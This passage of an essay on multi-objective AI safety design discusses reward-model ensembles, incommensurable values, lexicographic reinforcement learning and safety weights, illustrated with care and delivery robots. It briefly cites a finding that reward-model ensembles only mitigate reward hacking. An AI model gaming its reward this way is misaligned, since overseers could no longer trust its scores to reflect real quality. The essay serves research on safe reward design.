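Taking the minimum means comparing the three models' scores, which makes sense in a way that comparing helpfulness with harmlessness does not. All three models predict the same annotators' preferences on the same question, so one can be too optimistic about an answer and another too pessimistic. The developers are unsure how good the answer is, so they use the lowest estimate. Here the minimum is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which Rawls kept separate from fairness.

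The arbitrary zero point remains a problem even here. If the first model scores every answer to this prompt 10 points lower, its scores become −8 and −5. These are now the lowest scores for both answers, so taking the minimum selects the flawed one. Wang and colleagues remove this offset by subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer, so that the models share a zero point as well as a unit.

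The minimum score can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, which is likely if they learned from the same comparisons. If annotators tend to prefer answers written as lists, every model will probably overrate lists, so even the lowest score will be too high. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others whose title reports that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

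A developer can combine scores in both ways, using the lowest score from several harmlessness models as the safety score and a separate rule to weigh it against helpfulness. Taking the lowest score makes the safety score more cautious, but the rule for weighing it against helpfulness still needs a cut-off, a reference answer or a weight.

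## Duties and prohibitions that may have no common scale

A care robot in a nursing home answers call bells at night. At a resident's door, it can knock and wait for a reply or open the door immediately. If the resident has fallen, opening the door immediately brings help about ninety seconds sooner. If she only wanted a glass of water, it may mean the robot's camera records her undressed. The designer gives the robot a task score that falls with every second a resident waits and a safety score that falls with every intrusion. To add the scores, the designer needs to know how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one intrusion, and some people would say that no such number exists.

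Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018) that conflicts like this are normal. The many ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. They accept that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but they think an agent that maximises the expected value of a single number is poorly suited to handling such conflicts. They propose a list of utilities with a non-linear rule for choosing actions instead. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with warning that the relative size of the rewards in a weighted sum heavily influences what the agent learns. This matters most when the agent has to fulfil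 a duty completely. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however much time that saves.

This argument shows that there are several factors, but not that they lack a common scale. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that values are not incommensurable merely because there are several of them. A shopper, for example, weighs price against ripeness without much trouble.

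### Three ways to lack a scale

A common scale may exist even if nobody knows what it is. For example, most residents might be willing to wait two extra minutes to avoid one intrusion, but nobody has asked them. The designer could then reduce her uncertainty with interviews or a trial. Some philosophers think that whenever two options seem impossible to compare, we only lack the knowledge to rank them.

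People may also be able to rank outcomes but not measure the distances between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), reserves the word "incommensurable" for values without a common unit, and points out that people can often still rank them. The nurses might agree that prompt help without an intrusion is best, slow help without one is next, prompt help with one is third, and slow help with one is worst. This ranking is enough to choose between policies whose outcomes are certain. But a reinforcement learner works with averages, and ranks can't be averaged. If opening the door leads to the best outcome half the time and the third-best half the time, while knocking always leads to the second-best, the nurses' ranking doesn't settle which is better. It also doesn't provide the level comparisons that maximin needs, because the nurses ranked whole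 outcomes, not a delay against an intrusion.

In the most serious case, two options can't be ranked at all. Chang calls such options "incomparable", while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two options "incommensurable" if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The main argument that such options exist uses careers as its example.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The argument built on this example has three premises:

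1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It isn't, so the original careers aren't equally good, even though neither is better than the other.

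The same test applies to the care robot. If the designer can't say whether knocking or opening the door is better, she can ask whether a faster motor that saves one second per visit would make knocking better. If it wouldn't, the two policies were not tied. No single score can represent her view, because a score must either rank one policy higher or tie them, and any increase in one policy's score would break a tie.

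Critics mostly attack the first and third premises. John Broome and others think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it may be indeterminate, rather than false, that one career is better than the other. If "better" is vague, the designer can try every reasonable way of making it precise and see whether one policy always wins. For the delivery robot from earlier sections, if every reasonable reading makes ten centimetres of gap worth between 1.2 and 3 parcels, a weighted sum chooses the timid policy on all of them, so the vagueness doesn't affect the choice. Broome also has a more technical argument that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but it relies on a principle that faces many counterexamples.

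Raz accepts the conclusion and thinks reason permits either choice. He also thinks some relationships depend on refusing the comparison. People offered money to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant, and for Raz this is partly because treating companionship and money as incommensurable is a condition of having that kind of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more, because that would mean anyone who chose the money was acting against reason, which he denies.

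Chang objects that these attitudes lack the symmetry that incomparability requires. Someone who would never sell a friendship might gladly pay to gain one. That person seems to rank friendship far above money, at least up to some threshold, rather than not rank them at all. The objection seems to apply to the nursing home too, which would probably accept a slower robot to protect privacy but would be ashamed to give up privacy for speed.

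Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". Her standard example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, so if one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, he must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

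Whether options are on a par or incomparable affects what can justify a choice between them. Chang holds that a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, such as parity, and incomparable options have none. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option is not worse than any other, so choosing either of two incomparable options can be justified.

Some policies can be clearly worse than others even without a ranking of outcomes. The philosopher Caspar Hare discusses a gamble that shows this, and it can be adapted to the care robot. One schedule has the robot knock on odd nights and open doors without knocking on even nights. The other reverses the nights and is one second slower on every visit. If the nights are otherwise alike, comparing the schedules night by night doesn't show which is better, because each comparison is between knocking and opening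 the door. Over a month, though, both schedules cause the same number of intrusions on average, and the first is faster. Hare concludes that we should take the sure improvement. A designer who averages each objective separately would also choose the first schedule, without needing to put the objectives on a common scale.

### Whether every choice reveals an exchange rate

An engineer might reply that the debate is pointless because the robot has to do something at each door. If it waits ninety seconds to avoid an intrusion but wouldn't wait ten minutes, its designer has weighed privacy against delay, whether she admits it or not. It would be better to write that weighting down and argue about it.

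We can test this reply on the delivery robot's three policies. The fast policy scores 9 on the task and 3 on safety, the careful one 5 and 6, and the timid one 1 and 10. Suppose a designer prefers the careful policy to both others. Compared with the fast policy, she gives up four parcels for three units of gap, so a unit must be worth more than 4/3 of a parcel to her. Compared with the timid policy, she gives up four units of gap for four parcels, so a unit must be worth less than one parcel. No fixed exchange rate fits both preferences. Her view may still be sensible, for instance if she thinks extra room matters less once there is already plenty, but then we can infer only her ranking of the three policies from her choice, not an exchange rate.

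Even when a person's choice fits a rate, the rate may not identify their view. If the robot can mix policies, the maximin designer runs it fast in 60% of its hours, and the designer who required an average gap of 5 runs it fast in about 71%. A weighted sum can justify either mixture only if one unit of gap is worth exactly 8/7 of a parcel, so both choices imply the same rate even though the designers disagree about how the robot should drive.

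A rate inferred from behaviour also doesn't show that the behaviour was right. A nurse who opens doors without knocking near the end of her shift may simply be tired.

The engineer has a good point about consistency. Suppose the home treats knocking and opening as incomparable and accepts any change between them. It could replace its knocking routine with an opening routine, then replace that with a slower version of the original knocking routine. Each change looks permissible, but the home ends up with something plainly worse than it started with. Broome thinks this is not irrational if people disown their earlier choice when they change course, though endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. A home with many robots therefore has reason to settle on a policy and keep to it, but it can commit to one without having found a common scale for knocking and opening.

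### Learning with strict priority

One way to make such a commitment is to rank the objectives and never sacrifice a higher one for a lower one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that learn under this rule and uses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as its example of a task that calls for it.

The simpler version keeps a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of each action's value on each objective. In every state, the agent finds the highest estimate on the top objective and discards every action whose estimate is lower by more than a small tolerance $\tau$. It repeats this for each remaining objective in order of priority, considering only the actions not yet discarded, and then picks at random among those left. Suppose the care robot has the following estimates at a door.

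| Action | Expected intrusions | Expected delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Knock and wait for a reply | 0 | 90 |
| Knock and enter after half a minute | 0.02 | 30 |
| Open at once | 0.30 | 5 |

With a tolerance of 0.05 intrusions, the agent discards only the last action and enters after half a minute. With a tolerance of 0.01, it waits for a reply. Someone has to choose the tolerance in units of intrusions, but they don't have to convert between intrusions and seconds. An algorithm from 1998 set the tolerance to zero. Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so an agent with no tolerance would hardly ever use the second objective to choose an action.

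The agent updates its estimates much as an ordinary Q-learner does:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\Delta_i(s')$ contains only the actions that the higher-priority objectives have left in the next state. Without this restriction, the robot's time estimate for walking to a door would assume that it will open the door at once when it gets there, even though the privacy objective will rule that out.

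Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a policy that is best on the top objective and, among such policies, best on the next, and so on. They assume that the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and future rewards are discounted unless every policy is certain to end the episode. The learning rates must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. The tolerance must be positive but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in the same state. Read literally, this last condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the lower objectives would never matter, so presumably it covers only nonzero gaps.

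A designer generally can't know those gaps in advance. For her, a weaker result is more useful. With any tolerance, the policy's eventual shortfall on each of the top two objectives is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 intrusions per decision allows a total shortfall of up to 5 intrusions, because small concessions at many doors add up.

For neural networks that learn a policy directly, Skalse and colleagues train on all the objectives at once but at different speeds. The network adjusts fastest to the top objective. As it adjusts to the next one, a penalty grows whenever its score on the top objective falls more than the tolerance below the level it had reached.

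They compared both kinds of agent with three methods that maximise reward within a limit on cost, running each ten times in three simulations. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart that should stay within a safe region. LDQN, the agent that learned values, received about as much reward as ordinary learners while staying quite safe. The two policy-learning agents reduced cost further but received less reward.

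In the second simulation, a large grid with unsafe squares and random pushes, LDQN was the safest agent but never earned reward, much like the bottle-carrying agents that stalled in the gridworlds. The policy-learning agents did best. They earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods.

The third simulation was a busy road junction, where every agent crashed about as often as one acting at random. The lexicographic agents still got better at reaching their destination, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. That description is generous for a car, because if an agent can't learn to avoid collisions, its designer might prefer it to stop rather than get better at reaching its destination while still crashing. The method also doesn't protect anyone during training, since it guarantees only that the final policy will be safe.

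### What strict priority gives up

Suppose the delivery robot gets a fourth policy that delivers nothing and leaves pedestrians one millimetre more room than the timid policy does. Strict priority would select this policy, however many parcels the other policies deliver. Likewise, a care robot with no tolerance would leave someone on the floor for an hour to reduce the chance of an intrusion from one in a million to zero.

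Chang gives an example in which this kind of priority seems wrong even for human life. An emergency-room doctor could work efficiently for twenty hours a day, but she works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. She could have saved more lives in that time. Chang doesn't think the doctor has misjudged the value of life, because a balance of values is part of what matters in living a whole life. A life should come before a meal in a direct choice between them, but that doesn't mean it has priority over meals in every choice.

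A threshold resolves part of the objection. If the designer decides that a gap of sixty centimetres is enough, the extra millimetre no longer counts, and the robot drives carefully. But even just below the threshold, safety still has total priority over the task, as it did for the gridworld agents.

Moral philosophers often place the threshold on the consequences instead. On the moderate theories Chang describes, duties such as not lying outrank good consequences until the consequences become large enough, as when a lie would prevent a nuclear war. This threshold limits how much the agent may sacrifice for its duty, rather than setting a level at which the duty is satisfied. A care robot could have both kinds of threshold. It might treat one intrusion in a thousand visits as acceptable, and also open the door without knocking if it hears a resident choking. The second rule does compare privacy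 with help, but only at one point, and the staff may find that comparison easy even if they can't make it for an ordinary night.

### A weight large enough to act like a priority

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that strict priority and the weighted sum can lead to the same behaviour in a finite problem, even though only the weighted sum allows trade-offs between objectives. They divide the ethical reward into penalties for breaking norms and rewards for praiseworthy actions. A policy counts as ethical if it is the best possible on both, and they want the agent to learn the ethical policy with the highest task value. They show that a large enough weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal policy meet this standard.

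The proof needs only the fact that a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical policy falls short of the ethical one by some definite amount, so a large enough weight cancels whatever it gains on the task. The designer takes the largest weight that any unethical policy requires. In terms of the robot's scores, with $\pi^*$ as the policy she wants, the weight on safety must exceed

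$$\max_{\pi} \frac{J_{task}(\pi) - J_{task}(\pi^*)}{J_{safety}(\pi^*) - J_{safety}(\pi)},$$

where the maximum covers the policies that are less safe than $\pi^*$. Under strict priority, the delivery robot should be timid. The fast policy delivers 8 more parcels with 7 units less gap, which requires a weight above 8/7. The careful policy delivers 4 more with 4 units less, which requires a weight above 1. Any safety weight above 8/7 of the task weight therefore selects the timid policy.

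To find the smallest sufficient weight without checking every policy, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute only the policies that some weighted sum would choose, then compare the two most ethical of these. For the robot, these two are the timid and fast policies, because no weighted sum chooses the careful one. A designer who compared the timid policy with the careful one instead, because it is the second safest, would set the weight just above 1, and the robot would drive fast.

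The example is a small game in which litter blocks an agent's way. The agent gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It also gets 10 ethical points for pushing the litter into a bin and loses 10 for pushing it onto another agent. After discounting, three policies matter.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
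| Push the litter aside regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Put the litter in a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.70 |

With the weight at 0.71, an ordinary Q-learner settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The theorem assumes that a single policy is best on both parts of the ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this assumption to the principle that "ought" implies "can", but the assumption excludes many real conflicts. If the care robot has a duty to respect privacy and a duty to check on residents who don't answer, there may be no policy that is best on both. The two parts also share one weight, so someone has already put penalties and praise on a common scale.

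A weighted sum can also fail to reproduce strict priority on safety when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a robot can choose any speed $x$, gains $x$ on the task, and causes $x^2$ of harm. Strict priority on safety keeps it still. Maximising the weighted sum $x - wx^2$ gives a speed of $x = 1/(2w)$, which gets closer to zero as the weight $w$ rises but never reaches it. In practice, a speed that close to zero may be good enough.

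The theorem also concerns only the best policy. With a safety weight of 1.2, the delivery robot's totals are 12.6 for fast, 12.2 for careful and 13 for timid. The timid policy has the highest total, but if training fails to find it, the next best is the fast policy, whereas strict priority ranks the careful one second. A weight above 4/3 corrects the order of these three, but no weight does so for every mixture of policies. A robot that drives fast about 57.3% of the time and timidly otherwise averages 5.58 parcels and a gap of 5.99. Strict priority ranks this mixture below the careful policy, which has a gap of 6, but a weighted sum does so only if the weight is above 58. As a mixture's gap approaches 6 from below, the required weight grows without limit. This is why the embedding result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that a single reward generally can't reproduce this kind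 of ranking.

So a trained agent's behaviour is weak evidence of what its designer values. One designer might think that ten centimetres of gap are worth 1.2 parcels. Another might think that no number of parcels makes up for any loss of safety, and use a weight of 1.2 only because it is enough to get the behaviour she wants. Their robots drive identically until someone finds a policy that delivers 50 parcels an hour with a gap of 9.9. The first designer welcomes this policy, while the second has to raise her weight above 490 to rule it out.

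### Constraints compared with strict priority

A constraint requires a fixed level of safety, while strict priority requires the best level available. Skalse and colleagues think this favours strict priority when a designer wants the safest possible behaviour but doesn't know how safe the agent can be in its environment. The delivery robot, which cannot mix policies, shows how the rules react to a new option, here a policy that delivers nothing and keeps a gap of 14.

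| Rule | Original three policies | With the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority on safety | Timid | New policy |
| Priority with a tolerance of 4 | Careful | Timid |
| Gap of at least 6 | Careful | Careful |
| Gap of at least 12 | None qualifies | New policy |

The limit of 6 gives the same answer in both cases because it doesn't depend on what else is possible. For the same reason, the limit of 12 gives no answer with the original policies. In that case, thresholded lexicographic ordering would choose the timid policy instead.

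In *Safety embedding*, a 2025 workshop paper on work in progress, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues similarly argue that constraints are more flexible than strict priority when some cost is acceptable, but need more complex algorithms and advance knowledge of the range of the costs. They say strict priority usually takes less computation. They make these claims in the introduction and don't test them, since none of their experiments includes a constrained method.

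They did test a shortcut for finding the embedding weight. They trained a simulated car with the policy-learning algorithm from Skalse and colleagues, for 45 million steps with each of three random seeds. The safety reward favoured staying centred in the right-hand lane, penalised driving below 20 km/h, and deducted 2,000 points for crashing or leaving the road. The car finished 98.7% of its drives without crashing and reached the goal just as often, though it needed 998 of the 1,100 steps allowed. By the end of training, the algorithm's own weight on safety had settled at about 5.7, compared with 1 for the task.

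They then fixed the weight at 5.7 and trained a new car on the weighted sum. It never crashed, but it never reached the goal either. Its average speed was 7.5 km/h in the results table but 5.8 km/h in the text. The safety reward explains much of this behavior. A car could gain up to 0.625 points a step for good positioning and lose only 0.35 for driving at 10 km/h, so it could earn a net reward by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. With the same weight on a different track, a third car reached the goal in 98% of drives but didn't keep to the right-hand lane at all.

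Mayoral-Macau and colleagues conclude that the method built a safe environment, and they attribute the car's slowness to training that settled too early on a cautious policy. They plan to increase the penalty for low speed. As with the maximin algorithms, optimizing with the final weight from an adaptive run doesn't always recover the policy that produced that weight. The guarantee also doesn't cover the car, because it applies to finite problems and the car's steering and speed are continuous.

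### Leaving the choice to a person

If the designer doesn't know how to combine the objectives, she can have the algorithm return several policies and let someone choose. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say the usual approach is to compute every policy that would be best under some combining rule of a given kind. If the algorithm considers only weighted sums, it won't return the careful policy, and the delivery company won't learn that this policy exists.

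How much a person can add depends on why there is no common scale. If residents have a view about privacy that nobody has recorded, asking them supplies it. If the two options really are incomparable or on a par, a resident has no fact to report about which is better, but she can still decide. Raz sees such cases as an opportunity to exercise the will, and Chang thinks that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can create new ones by committing ourselves to an option. On this view, a resident who says "always knock" creates a new reason for the robot to knock, one that couldn't have been inferred from the scores.

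That is a reason to ask the resident rather than the designer, and to ask her before the night she falls, because a robot that stops at the door to request instructions is already making her wait. The robot also needs to record her answer, so that later software updates don't change its behavior in steps that each seem acceptable but together leave her worse off. Only she should be able to change that answer.
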